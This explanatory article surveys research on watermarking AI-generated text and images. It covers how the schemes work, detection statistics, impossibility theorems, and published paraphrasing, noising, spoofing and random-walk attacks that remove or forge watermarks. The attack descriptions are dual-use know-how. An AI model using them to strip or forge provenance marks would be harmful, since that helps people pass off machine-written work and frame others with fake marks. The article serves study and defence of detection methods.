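# Can watermarks on AI-generated content survive attack? The robustness and impossibility debate

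## How AI watermarks work and how their robustness is measured

An AI watermark is a hidden statistical signal that a developer adds to text or images during or just after generation. Software can later recognise the output by detecting this signal with a key, a secret value that determines the watermark's pattern. Developers hope to use watermarks to catch machine-written essays, trace spam and propaganda, and keep AI output out of the training data for later models. People who submit machine-written essays or spread spam and propaganda have a reason to remove the watermark, and since 2023 computer scientists have disagreed about whether any watermark can survive deliberate attempts to remove it.

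### Marking text

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, from a vocabulary that typically holds 50,000 tokens or more. At each step, the model gives every token a score, called a logit, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and", after which "grey" and "overcast" both have a fair chance of coming next and "sugary" has almost none. The choice between "grey" and "overcast" hardly matters to the reader, and text watermarks are embedded in choices like this.

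One way to watermark text is to change the probabilities with which a language model chooses each token. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, January 2023) proposed a method for doing this. Before each token is chosen, a hash function turns the previous token into a number, which is used to split the vocabulary pseudorandomly into a green list and a red list. The green list contains a fraction γ of the vocabulary. In the simplest version, the model may choose only green tokens, so it cannot write "Obama" after "Barack" if "Obama" is on the red list. The practical version instead adds a fixed bonus to the logit, or score, of every green token. This makes green tokens more likely to be chosen when many tokens have similar scores, but changes almost nothing when one token scores far above the rest. If the hash also uses a secret key, outsiders cannot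 work out the lists.

The detector does not need the language model at all. It recomputes the green list at every position and counts how many tokens fall on it. A person writing without knowledge of the lists lands on green a fraction γ of the time, so for G green tokens in a passage of T tokens the test is:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The value z is the number of standard deviations by which the number of green tokens exceeds what chance would produce. If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked passage of 200 tokens is expected to contain 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the detector finds 130, z is 30 divided by 7.1, or about 4.2. An unmarked passage would score that high about once in 100,000 times.

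A watermark is easier to detect in a longer passage. With the same 65% share of green tokens, a passage of 50 tokens scores only 2.1, which unwatermarked text would reach by chance about once in 60 passages, while a passage of 800 tokens scores 8.5. An edit that only weakens the green bias may therefore hide the watermark in a paragraph but not in an essay. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had a small open model write watermarked passages of about 200 tokens. These contained 159.5 green tokens on average, and 98.4% of them passed a threshold of z = 4.

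Using more of the earlier tokens in the hash makes a watermark harder to forge but somewhat easier to remove, at least in the plain version of the scheme. If the hash uses only one token, an attacker who gathers enough output can tabulate which tokens tend to follow which, and so recover part of the lists. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) describes the general form, which uses a window of several preceding tokens. A longer window makes that tabulation impractical, but each token someone changes then scrambles the lists for all the later positions whose hash includes it.

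The other way to mark text keeps the model's probabilities but uses the key, instead of random chance, to choose each token. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described this idea in November 2022, while on leave at OpenAI, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. A function that depends on the key assigns a number to every short run of tokens. When the model considers several next tokens equally probable, the software picks the one that gives the highest number. The choice looks random without the key, but someone who has it can add up the numbers over the whole text and see that the total is suspiciously large. Tokens with unequal probabilities need a more technical rule, which Aaronson calls the Gumbel Softmax Scheme in *Theory and AI Alignment*. His prototype needed a few hundred tokens to give a reasonable signal. Anthropic compares the principle to a board game in which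 the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game is played as before, but anyone who knows pi can check the record of moves afterwards.

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, now in commercial use, belongs to the same family. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a knockout tournament. In the paper's example, the software draws eight candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and pairs them off. A keyed function gives each candidate a 0 or a 1, and the higher number wins, with ties broken at random. A second function decides the next round and a third decides the final. The detector averages these numbers over the text, and a watermarked passage averages above the one-half expected by chance.

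With two candidates in each match, the chance of choosing each token, averaged over the random seeds, exactly equals the probability the model assigned it. The green-list bonus changes those probabilities. This difference is less important for robustness than it sounds, because both methods store their evidence in the choice of tokens, so replacing tokens weakens both.

Both also need the model to have more than one good option for the next token. After "2 + 2 =" the model will write "4" whatever the key, and forcing any other token would make the answer wrong. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a prompt that asks for the solution to a set of linear equations in a prescribed format. Only one good output exists, so a watermarked model and a student who solved the equations would write the same string, and no detector could tell them apart. The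 amount of choice is called entropy, and it is low in code, factual statements and light proofreading. It is also low in text the model has memorised. In one example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the model reproduced a news story almost word for word, and detection failed because the passage scored z = −1.13, slightly below chance. Dathathri and colleagues add that larger models tend to have lower entropy, which leaves less room for a watermark.

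### Marking images

The traditional way to watermark an image is to change the finished picture very slightly, either in its pixels or in the frequencies that make it up. The watermark that shipped with the open model Stable Diffusion worked this way. Some newer systems train one neural network to add the changes and another to read them.

The alternative depends on how current image generators work. Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to pictures and having the model estimate that noise so it can be removed. To create a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of many steps until a clean picture remains.

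Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Ring Watermarks*, put their signal into the starting noise. They write a pattern of concentric rings into its Fourier transform, which describes the noise as a sum of waves, before the model generates the image as usual. To detect the mark, the model's owner runs the process backwards to estimate the starting noise, then checks it for the rings. Rotating an image rotates its Fourier transform by the same angle, and turning a ring about its centre leaves it unchanged, so the pattern should withstand rotation fairly well. Because the mark affects the layout of the scene as well as its fine detail, a marked image can differ considerably from the one the model would otherwise have produced. Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, use the size of this difference to divide image watermarks into low-perturbation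 and high-perturbation methods, with Tree-Ring in the second group.

### Two attacks and the error rates

An attacker may try to remove a watermark or to spoof one. Removal means changing watermarked output so that the detector no longer flags it. Spoofing means making the detector flag content that the watermarked model did not produce, for instance so that an abusive text appears to come from a particular company's model.

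Researchers measure the damage with a pair of rates. The detection rate is the share of watermarked content that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unwatermarked content that it wrongly flags. Neither means much alone, because a detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. Moving the threshold trades one against the other. Before any attack, the green-list scheme detected 99.8% of AI text at a false positive rate of 1% in a comparison with human-written news, according to Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*

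Many papers also report AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random watermarked item above a random unwatermarked one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but a high value can hide poor detection at low false positive rates. Wen and colleagues averaged their results over untouched Stable Diffusion images and six common manipulations. The ring pattern reached an AUROC of 0.975, but the detector caught only 69% of the marked images at a false positive rate of 1%.

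A detector used to accuse people needs a very low false positive rate. Zhang and colleagues mention professors who might routinely run a detector over hundreds or thousands of submissions. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which 200 carry a watermark, and the detector finds nearly all of those. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 98 of the 9,800 unwatermarked essays, so about a third of the accused students are innocent. A threshold of z = 4 lowers the false positive rate to about 3 in 100,000 and the expected number of false accusations to 0.3. The higher threshold also makes the watermark easier to evade, because an attacker only needs to push the score below 4 rather than down to chance.

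A watermark can offer such low false-positive rates because the randomness comes from the key. A key drawn independently of a human-written text is unlikely to match it, whatever the text says, and calculating the rate requires no theory of how people write. But if "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written article gains a green token each time it repeats the name, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase only once.

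### What a watermark has to survive

Low error rates on unaltered output don't show that a watermark is robust. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model could end each answer with the sentence "This text was generated by an AI model." A detector would easily find this sentence, but anyone could delete it.

They therefore distinguish two standards. A strong watermark cannot be removed by any attacker with limited computing power without clearly lowering the quality of the output. A weak watermark has to survive only a specified set of changes, such as copying, cropping or light editing. Under the strong standard, quality means how well the output responds to the prompt, not how closely it matches the original output. A student who removes the mark from an essay can therefore change its argument, so long as the new version would earn the same grade. Weak watermarks can still keep AI text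 out of training data, where nobody may be trying to hide it, and make cheating more of a nuisance. Much of the disagreement over whether watermarks "work" comes from people applying different standards.

Watermarks are also easy to confuse with two other ways of identifying AI content. One is to use AI-text classifiers, such as the commercial service Pangram, which look for habits of phrasing and other statistical differences between human and machine writing. Classifiers have the advantage of needing no cooperation from the model's developer, whereas a watermark detector works only if the developer added a watermark. But these differences may shrink as models improve, and nobody can calculate a classifier's false positive rate in advance for every kind of writer. Dathathri and colleagues note that such tools may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often.

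Signed metadata is another way to record where a file came from. Under the open standard C2PA, which camera makers also use, software attaches a cryptographically signed note of the file's origin. The signature makes the note hard to forge, but the note is stored alongside the picture, so a screenshot loses it, whereas a watermark is supposed to stay with the content.

### The early claims about edits

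In early 2023, estimates of a watermark's robustness came mostly from calculation. Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered a passage of 1,000 tokens, all of them green, and an attacker who knows the lists and changes 200 tokens in the most damaging way. Each change can turn two tokens red, the changed one and its successor, which leaves 600 green tokens and a z-score of about 6.3. To bring the green count down to chance, the attacker would have to change a quarter of the text. Without knowledge of the lists, 200 changes produce only about 200 red tokens on average, and the z-score stays near 19. These figures are for the strict rule that forbids red tokens. Passages marked with the milder bonus were only about 80% green to begin with, so fewer changes would bring them down to chance.

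They also tested the milder version, in which a smaller language model replaced words at random positions. Replacing 10% of the words lowered the AUROC by only 0.01. Replacing 30% badly damaged both the mark and the text, whose perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts it, tripled. For images, Wen and colleagues claimed in May 2023 that Tree-Ring was far more robust than the marks then in use, based on tests with rotation, JPEG compression, cropping, blurring, added noise and colour changes. These changes happen in ordinary handling, and none was designed to target the ring pattern.

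An obvious way to attack a watermark is to rewrite whole sentences. Aaronson conceded in his 2022 lecture that if someone used another AI to paraphrase the output, "we’re not going to be able to detect that". Kirchenbauer and colleagues were more hopeful. They assumed that the attacker's own models would be much weaker than the watermarked one, so an automatic paraphrase would make the text less fluent. They argued that anyone with an equally good model would have no reason to use the watermarked one.

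## 2023: removing and forging watermarks in text and images

Rewording a finished passage is easier than writing it, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues overlooked in their optimism about paraphrasing. A student might need a powerful watermarked model to solve a problem but only a modest one to rephrase the solution. Soheil Feizi, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, and his group tested this on text in March 2023 (Sadasivan and colleagues) and turned to images that autumn (Saberi and colleagues). Each paper contains a removal attack, a spoofing attack and a theorem about the limits of detection.

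### Paraphrasing watermarked text

For the main test, Sadasivan and colleagues gave an open model from the OPT family the first 300 or so tokens of each of 1,000 long news articles. The model, with the green-list watermark switched on, continued each article for about 300 tokens. They used the next 300 tokens of the real articles as the human comparison and set the detector's threshold to flag 1% of those human passages. A second model, without a watermark, then reworded the watermarked text.

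Rewording the text once with an 11-billion-parameter paraphrasing model cut detection from 99.8% to 80.7%, and rewording it once with a 7-billion-parameter chat model cut it to 54.6%. Rewording the output a second time brought detection below 50%, and five rounds brought it below 20%. An attacker who can also query the detector does better by keeping whichever version scores lowest, which cut detection to 4% for a smaller OPT model.

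Both paraphrasers were smaller than the 13-billion-parameter model that wrote the text, which counts against the idea that an attacker needs an equally good model. However, the chat model was newer than OPT and probably a better writer. The paper's appendix has a cleaner comparison, in which the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 reworded text written by the 13-billion-parameter version. That test used a watermark that leaves token probabilities unchanged. Detection fell from 98.8% to 53.2% after one round of paraphrasing and 26.4% after five, so green-list watermarks aren't the only ones vulnerable to paraphrasing.

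Whether this counts as removal depends on how good the reworded text is. For each paraphraser, crowd workers compared 20 watermarked passages with their five successive rewordings and rated the rewordings from 1 to 5. For preserving content, 70% of the specialised paraphraser's rewordings and 83% of the chat model's scored 4 or 5. For grammar, 89% and 88% did. These figures are averages over all five rounds, and a content score of 4 allows minor factual details to change. By the fifth round, when the watermark was weakest, 61% of the specialised paraphraser's versions scored 4 or 5 for content, and 17.5% shared only a topic with the original. In one published example, an appendix operation becomes the removal of "a large primary cancer and five smaller growths".

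The attack did better on an automatic test. The group reworded 200 reference passages and had a model answer questions about them. After five rounds of rewording, the model got at least 95.5% right, compared with 97% using the originals. Rewording therefore does damage the text, but unevenly, and how much this matters depends on the attacker. A spammer can tolerate a changed detail, and so can a student whose grade stays the same.

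After Sadasivan and colleagues repeatedly paraphrased watermarked passages of 50 or 100 tokens, the detector did about as well as guessing. Watermarks in longer passages held up better, but the group left open how much protection length would ultimately give.

Later attacks are stronger and do less harm to the text. *LLM Watermark Evasion via Bias Inversion* (Hwang, Park and Ok, 2026) describes an attack that evaded detection more than 99% of the time across a varied set of research watermarks, including Aaronson's scheme. It needed no access to the watermarked model or the detector, and it preserved meaning considerably better than earlier attacks. The main tests used 230-token passages from a small OPT model, but the attack also worked at 600 tokens.

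### A limit on every text detector

The theorem in Sadasivan and colleagues applies to any method of telling AI text from human text, with or without a watermark. It uses the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of texts written by a model and by people. TV is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of texts. If some set contains 70% of what the model writes and 50% of what people write, and no other set has a bigger gap, then TV is 0.2. TV ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no text in common.

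Once someone fixes its threshold, a detector amounts to a set of texts, namely those it flags. Its detection rate therefore can't exceed its false positive rate by more than TV. Applying this limit at every threshold and working out the area under the curve gives:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.2, the best possible detector reaches 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, not much better than guessing. With a TV of 0.5, the limit is 0.875. Even a detector at that limit would not be reliable enough to justify accusing anyone, because catching 90% of AI text at a false positive rate of 1% requires a TV of at least 0.89.

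Feizi's group argued that the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text will shrink as models get better at imitating people. The evidence for this is fairly thin. Nobody can measure this distance directly because there are too many possible texts, so the group sorted the vocabulary into five classes and compared short sequences of classes. By that measure, larger GPT-2 models came closer to human web text than smaller ones did. But grouping tokens hides differences between the two kinds of text, so the true distances may be much larger than these estimates.

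For watermarked text, the bound by itself places almost no limit on detection. A watermark shifts the model's output away from human writing in a way that the key reveals. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured a 98.4% detection rate at z = 4, which implies a TV of at least 0.98, so the theorem permits a nearly perfect detector.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues later objected that TV is close to 1 even for ordinary AI text. Models sample tokens with a pseudorandom generator, so a model started from a given seed can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible texts, and a person would almost never write one of them. Sadasivan and colleagues replied that a detector without the seed can't find this difference in any feasible amount of computing time, and they proved a version of the bound that allows for it. Their reply seems right for unwatermarked text, but it doesn't apply to watermarked text,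 because the detector has the key, which plays the same role as the seed.

The theorem also applies to paraphrased text. The two distributions are then a paraphrasing model's rewordings of a passage and people's rewordings of it. If the total variation distance between them is 0.2 and the detector flags 1% of the human rewordings, it can flag at most 21% of the model's. Catching more of the model's rewordings would require falsely flagging more of the human ones.

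Only experiments can show how close real paraphrasers come to human writing, and the experiments above give a minimum distance. After one rewording, the detector still caught 80.7% or 54.6% of the passages while flagging 1% of human text. TV must then have been at least about 0.80 or 0.54, so the reworded passages were far from indistinguishable from human text. The paper's case against watermarks therefore rests mostly on the measured attacks, and the theorem describes where better paraphrasers might lead.

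Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the bound for a single text and disputed the pessimism about detection in general. Someone who wants to know whether a social media account is a bot can collect hundreds of posts. If the posts are independent, the TV between whole collections of posts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow. With a TV of 0.1, the best detector of single posts has an AUROC of about 0.6, but with enough posts it can get as close to 1 as anyone likes. The number of posts needed is on the order of:

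(1/TV²) · log(1/(1 − A))

Here A is the target AUROC. Halving TV quadruples the number of samples needed. Detection is impossible in principle only if the two distributions are identical, though telling nearly identical ones apart may require more text than anyone could collect. In one of the paper's experiments, judging two passages together instead of one raised a simple detector's AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. Paraphrasing lowered another detector's performance by roughly 15%, but its results still improved with longer text.

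Sadasivan and colleagues answered that sentences in a document depend on one another, that a teacher can't ask a student for many essays, and that people may edit what a bot posts. Chakraborty and colleagues do extend their result to dependent samples, but detection then requires more of them. Sadasivan and colleagues' answer is convincing for a single essay but much less so for a spam account. Chakraborty and colleagues studied AI text in general, but the same reasoning suggests that if paraphrasing leaves a faint trace of a watermark in every post, the account could still be detected.

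### Blurring faint image watermarks

The argument is more exact for images, because the distance between two pictures is easy to calculate. An image is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. A faint watermark moves that point a short distance. Saberi and colleagues add random noise to the image, which moves the point to a random position in a surrounding cloud. If the cloud is much wider than the distance the watermark moved the point, the clouds around the watermarked and unwatermarked versions overlap almost completely, and nobody can reliably tell which version a noisy image came from. A diffusion model then removes the noise to produce a clean picture, but it can't recover what the noise destroyed because it works only from the noisy image.

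This puts a lower limit on the detector's mistakes. Call the share of watermarked images that it misses after the attack the removal error, and the share of unwatermarked images that it wrongly flags after the same treatment the spoofing error. For any detector:

removal error + spoofing error ≥ 1 − erf(r / 2√2), where r = √ᾱ · W / √(1 − ᾱ)

W is the Wasserstein distance between unwatermarked and watermarked images, which is the average distance the unwatermarked images would have to move to match the watermarked distribution, when the two sets are paired to make that average as small as possible. ᾱ sets the mix of image and noise. The attack multiplies the image by √ᾱ and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of √(1 − ᾱ), so ᾱ = 1 leaves the image unchanged and ᾱ = 0 leaves only noise. The Gauss error function, erf, rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The ratio r is the size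 of the watermark's displacement in standard deviations of the noise.

At r = 1 the two error rates must add up to at least 0.62, so a detector that wrongly flags 1% of the treated unwatermarked images would miss at least 61% of the watermarked ones. At r = 4 they need only add up to 0.05, so the theorem hardly constrains the detector. An attacker can lower r by adding more noise, but the diffusion model then has to generate more of the picture. With better denoising, the attacker can add more noise for the same loss of quality.

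The erf term is the total variation distance between two Gaussian noise distributions whose means are r standard deviations apart. Both theorems therefore follow from the same limit on telling two distributions apart, and for images the attacker can bring the distributions closer by choosing how much noise to add. However, the spoofing error here counts unwatermarked images that have also been noised and denoised, which ordinary photographs have not. In the experiments, this treatment mainly lowered the scores of watermarked images and did not consistently raise those of unwatermarked images, so in practice most errors are missed watermarks.

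Saberi and colleagues tried this on 100 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, and on watermarked copies of them. The AUROC for several faint watermarks fell below 0.65, which is a clear failure. However, 100 images are too few to measure detection at low false positive rates, because a rate of 1% corresponds to a single photograph.

Tree-Ring, a high-perturbation watermark, withstood the noise, as expected from the theorem. The group therefore tried a different attack, which requires a collection of watermarked images but no access to the detector. Very small changes to the pixels reduced Tree-Ring's AUROC to 0.14, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. StegaStamp, a watermark that a neural network adds to the finished picture, was harder to defeat. Reducing its detector to guessing took changes about six times as large, which might be visible. This second attack has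 no theorem to support it, so its success against two designs doesn't show that it would work on every high-perturbation watermark.

Feizi was less guarded in the press than in the paper. In *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks*, which TRAILS, a Maryland AI institute, reprinted from *WIRED*, he says "We broke all of them" and, of faint watermarks, "There's no hope." The paper concludes that designing a robust watermark is "not necessarily impossible", but the watermark would have to change the image substantially, resist a classifier trained on examples, and not be transferable from one picture to another.

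The theorem supports much of Feizi's pessimism about faint watermarks. For other watermarks, the paper's conclusion fits the evidence better than his comments in the interview do. The first general argument against strong watermarks was the impossibility proof of November 2023, which takes a different approach. Tom Goldstein, who helped design both the green-list scheme and Tree-Ring, told the same reporter that watermarking was a form of harm reduction: "It's OK to have a system that can only detect some things."

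### Forging a watermark

Sadasivan and colleagues also tested spoofing against the green-list scheme that hashes only the previous token. They queried the watermarked model a million times and used its outputs to estimate the green lists for 181 common words. Text that people wrote using these estimates almost always scored higher than genuine watermarked output, and the detector's AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.013. An attacker needs to make the million queries only once and can then forge any amount of text.

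Other green-list schemes had similar problems. MIT Technology Review's *It’s easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* reported in 2024 that researchers at ETH Zürich had studied five of them and learned enough from the models' answers to forge the watermark about 80% of the time and remove it about 85% of the time. Approximate knowledge of the lists helps with both attacks, so a scheme that leaks its lists is vulnerable to both. Nikola Jovanović, one of the researchers, said of watermarks, "If it's better than nothing, it is still useful," and still considered them the most promising way to detect AI text.

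Forgers have since come to need far fewer examples. The attack in *RLSpoofer* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) trained on 100 pairs of texts and succeeded 62% of the time against one of the six schemes tested. An earlier method that trained on 10,000 pairs managed about 6%. To count as a success, the forged text also had to keep the meaning of the original. Because the 62% applies to only one scheme, it shouldn't be read as a typical rate.

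Image watermarks can also be forged. Saberi and colleagues got detectors to flag ordinary photographs as watermarked without knowing how the watermarks worked. Their attack made detection less reliable for every watermarking method they tested, though some methods resisted it much better than others. They worried mainly that someone could make obscene pictures appear to come from a particular company's generator. The same attack could presumably help someone dismiss a genuine photograph as AI-made.

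### Image watermarks under ordinary editing

Editing an image can also remove its watermark unintentionally. Many image editors now take a written instruction and use a generative model to redraw some or all of the picture. Lee and Cho (2026), in *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing*, tested eight watermarks that sit in a diffusion model's starting noise or that a detector recovers by running the model backwards. They used five editing methods and a nominal false positive rate of 1%. After a single edit at the main settings, detectors still found seven of the watermarks in 98.6% to 100% of cases, but found Tree-Ring in only 63% to 80%. After five edits in a row, Tree-Ring's detection rate was 6%, while five of the other watermarks stayed at 100%, so some of the designs that followed Tree-Ring are evidently much sturdier.

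Results for other watermarks are worse. In *Are Watermarked Images Editable?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) edited pictures with FLUX.1 Kontext, a large instruction-following image editor, and could then detect three recent watermarks in only 16% to 75% of cases at a false positive rate of 1%. One of the three survived in 99.9% of a set of church pictures under an older editor, but in only 33.9% under FLUX.1 Kontext. Retraining the watermark reader on edited images did not help, which suggests that the edit had erased the signal rather than disguised it.

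Wu and colleagues then trained the editor itself to preserve the watermark, and detection rose to between 97.8% and 100%. This would protect watermarks when people use a cooperating editing service, but anyone who wants to remove a watermark can use a different service.

The robustness of the sturdier designs is also in some doubt. Yeh, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking* that researchers have overestimated the robustness of watermarks placed in a diffusion model's latent space, the compressed representation in which it builds an image. To read such a watermark, the detector has to convert the picture back into that representation, which can magnify small changes to the pixels. Their mathematical bound covers the worst case, so a change that exceeds it removes the guarantee of detection but doesn't necessarily defeat the watermark.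 Lee and Cho tested ordinary edits but not deliberate removal, so their high detection rates are evidence of a good weak watermark but don't show whether it meets the strong standard.

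## 2023 to 2025: the impossibility proof and the tests of its assumptions

In November 2023, Zhang and colleagues at Harvard, George Mason and Sapienza universities proved that no watermark can meet the strong standard if two assumptions hold. The proof applies to any text or image scheme with a low false positive rate. The attacker does not need the key, the detector or knowledge of which scheme is in use.

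The attacker also has an easier task than the paraphrasers of early 2023, which had to keep the meaning of each passage. Under the strong standard, a new answer may change the meaning as long as it responds to the prompt as well as the original.

### The random walk

The two assumptions concern the attacker's tools, which Zhang and colleagues call oracles. The attacker uses a quality oracle to judge whether a changed answer is still as good as the original. This oracle could be another language model, or the watermarked model itself, since anyone can ask it to grade an essay. The attacker uses a perturbation oracle to make small random changes, such as replacing a few words. The assumption allows most of these changes to spoil the text, as long as some fixed share do not.

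The attacker repeatedly makes a random change and keeps it only if the quality oracle accepts the result. This produces a random walk among the good answers to the prompt. Zhang and colleagues assume that the walk is irreducible, meaning that it can get from any good answer to any other without passing through a bad one. They also assume that it is aperiodic, meaning that it doesn't cycle among the answers at regular intervals. By a standard theorem, after enough steps, the chance of being at any particular answer no longer depends on where the walk began. The walk has then mixed, and the number of steps this takes is the mixing time.

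Suppose a prompt has 1,000 good answers and the key marks 10 of them. The watermarked model returns one of those 10, and the attacker starts walking from there. The quality oracle keeps the walk among the 1,000 good answers. If the walk is equally likely to end at any of them, it ends at a marked one 1% of the time. That is also the false positive rate, the chance that the key marks an answer somebody chose without knowing the key.

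The answers don't have to be equally likely. Suppose the attacker's editing software leads half of all walks to the same answer. The developer drew the key without reference to that software, so that answer still has only a 1% chance of being marked. A detector that caught the attacker's final text more often than this would also have to flag more unwatermarked text.

In its basic form, the theorem gives the attacker a success rate of about (1 − ε)/2, where ε is the false positive rate. At ε = 10%, that is 45%. The rate is halved because Zhang and colleagues assume only that the attacker's random walk mixes among answers at least as good as the watermarked model's median output. About half of the model's answers fall below the median, and the theorem gives no guarantee for those. If the walk also mixes at lower quality, the success rate rises towards 1 − ε, the most that any attacker without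 the key can expect.

The number of changes the attacker has to try is proportional to the mixing time divided by the share of changes that preserve quality. The theorem doesn't put a figure on the mixing time. Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, a study from UCLA that later tested the assumptions, give the usual upper bound:

mixing time ≤ C · log(1/(πδ)) / (1 − g)

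Here C is a constant, π is the long-run probability of the least likely answer, and δ is how far from fully mixed the attacker is willing to stop. g is the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the table of step probabilities. It lies between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 1, the longer the starting point influences the walk. The number of good answers has little effect, since even 10¹⁰⁰ equally likely ones would contribute a factor of only about 230. But if only a few narrow routes connect large groups of answers, g may be so close to 1 that the walk would never finish in practice. Nobody can calculate g for essays, because the table would need a row for every possible essay.

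### Whether small edits connect the good answers

Zhang and colleagues argue that any prompt that allows watermarking also allows perturbation. Watermarking requires a prompt with many good answers, and an attacker can therefore change the watermarked answer into another good one.

This shows that there are many good answers, but not that small edits connect them. Harel-Canada and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks for a story, to which both *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* would be good responses. A walk from one to the other would have to pass through mixtures of the two. Most of these would probably be incoherent, and the quality oracle would reject those. An attacker could reach the other story by making larger edits, which the theorem allows as long as the walk still mixes, or by tolerating a temporary drop in quality, which the original theorem doesn't cover.

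Gaps of this kind don't necessarily stop the attack. If the 1,000 answers in the example split into two unconnected halves, each with five marked answers, a walk confined to one half still ends on a marked answer 1% of the time. In *Disappearing Ink*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed this case for computer programs, using reversible edits that leave a program's behaviour unchanged. They proved that the walk mixes within the set of programs it can reach. They also had to assume that the detector flags about the same share of programs in every such set, which held in 96% of the 1,620 sets they tested. In each of two programming languages, at least one attack brought the AUROC of all three watermarks below 0.6. The altered programs behaved as before but were harder to read, so the result is a greater concern for tracing malicious code than for grading homework.

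Zhang and colleagues also expected progress in AI to favour the attacker. They reasoned that checking an answer is usually no harder than writing one, so a model that writes better essays should also be a better quality oracle. They then imagined a user who adds arbitrary mathematical conditions to a prompt until only one good answer is likely to satisfy them all. A model that could find that answer would have no freedom to vary it to hide a watermark, but the models of November 2023 could not find such answers.

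### The 2023 experiments

To test the attack, Zhang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B continue news articles for 200 tokens under each of three watermarks. They used a much weaker model to replace short spans of the text and a model trained to predict human preferences to select which replacements to keep. The average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green-list scheme, from 8.2 to 1.5 for a variant designed to resist edits, and from 3.5 to 0.7 for a scheme that leaves token probabilities unchanged.

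All three averages ended below 1.645, the threshold for a false positive rate of 5%. This is a lenient test of removal, because when the average is 1.6, many individual passages probably still score above 1.645, though few would reach the z = 4 that a cautious university might require. The group chose just enough steps to bring the average below the threshold, and expected longer runs to weaken the watermark further.

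GPT-4 then compared the original passages with the attacked versions in cases where the attack had worked. It strongly preferred the original only 7 to 9 percentage points more often than the attacked version. In a control, the weak editing model wrote 40 continuations by itself, and GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked text every time. The attacker therefore relied on Llama's text for quality that the weak model could not produce alone.

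The group also tried the attack on images, using a diffusion model to repaint small random squares. This made two watermarks much harder to detect. The average p-value (the probability of scoring that high by chance) rose from below 0.00002 to 0.06 for one and 0.21 for the other. Zhang and colleagues called these results preliminary because the repainting model was only slightly weaker than the one that made the images.

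None of these experiments tested whether the random walks had mixed, meaning that their outputs no longer depended on the starting point. They showed that the attack could lower detection scores, which might happen long before the walks mixed.

### Testing for mixing and for quality

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested for mixing directly. They used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to write watermarked essays, news articles and stories, then attacked one of two responses to the same prompt. A language model then had to identify which response the attacked text came from. If the attack had fully mixed the text, the model's accuracy would be 50%, the same as chance.

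In 4,555 such tests, covering seven kinds of edit from single words to whole documents, the origin was always identifiable. Llama alone identified it in 98.8% of tests, and two stronger models resolved the remaining 53. The walks ran for between 100 and 1,000 steps, with more steps for smaller edits. The result is unsurprising for the smallest edits, because 1,000 random single-word replacements in a 500-word article would leave about one word in seven untouched. But rewriting whole documents up to 100 times didn't hide the origin either, so full mixing seems to require far more edits than an ordinary attacker would consider making.

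The quality oracle also did worse than Zhang and colleagues had hoped. The UCLA group collected 795 human judgements on whether edited texts were still as good as the originals, then measured how well automatic judges agreed with them. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o trained further on this task, reached an F1 score of 77.4%. (F1 combines how often a judge's positive verdicts are right with the share of actual positives it finds.) Such mistakes accumulate over hundreds of steps, ruining the text when the judge approves bad edits and stopping the walk when it rejects good ones.

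Finally, they measured how often the attack removed three watermarks: the green-list scheme, and SIR and Adaptive, which both take account of the meaning of the preceding text. The attack brought 26.1% of texts below a threshold that about 2.3% of unwatermarked texts would exceed. Ten volunteers then compared up to 20 successfully attacked texts in each category with the originals, without knowing which was which. The volunteers rated about 40% of the attacked texts at least as good as the originals, and counting only those as successes lowered the average success rate to 10.5%.

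### Removal without mixing

The origin tests are strong evidence against full mixing, but an attacker doesn't need it to remove a watermark. A judge can trace a text by its topic, its examples or the order of its argument, while a green-list detector checks only which tokens follow which. In the UCLA group's own data, sentence-by-sentence rewriting lowered SIR's average detection score from 5.3 to 0.5, and 74.7% of the texts escaped detection even though their origins were still recognisable. *Chainwash* (2026) has a similar result for a diffusion language model, which writes by refining a whole passage instead of adding one token at a time. Repeated rewording by other models removed the watermark from about 95% of the initially detected texts in the strongest settings, and largely kept their meaning.

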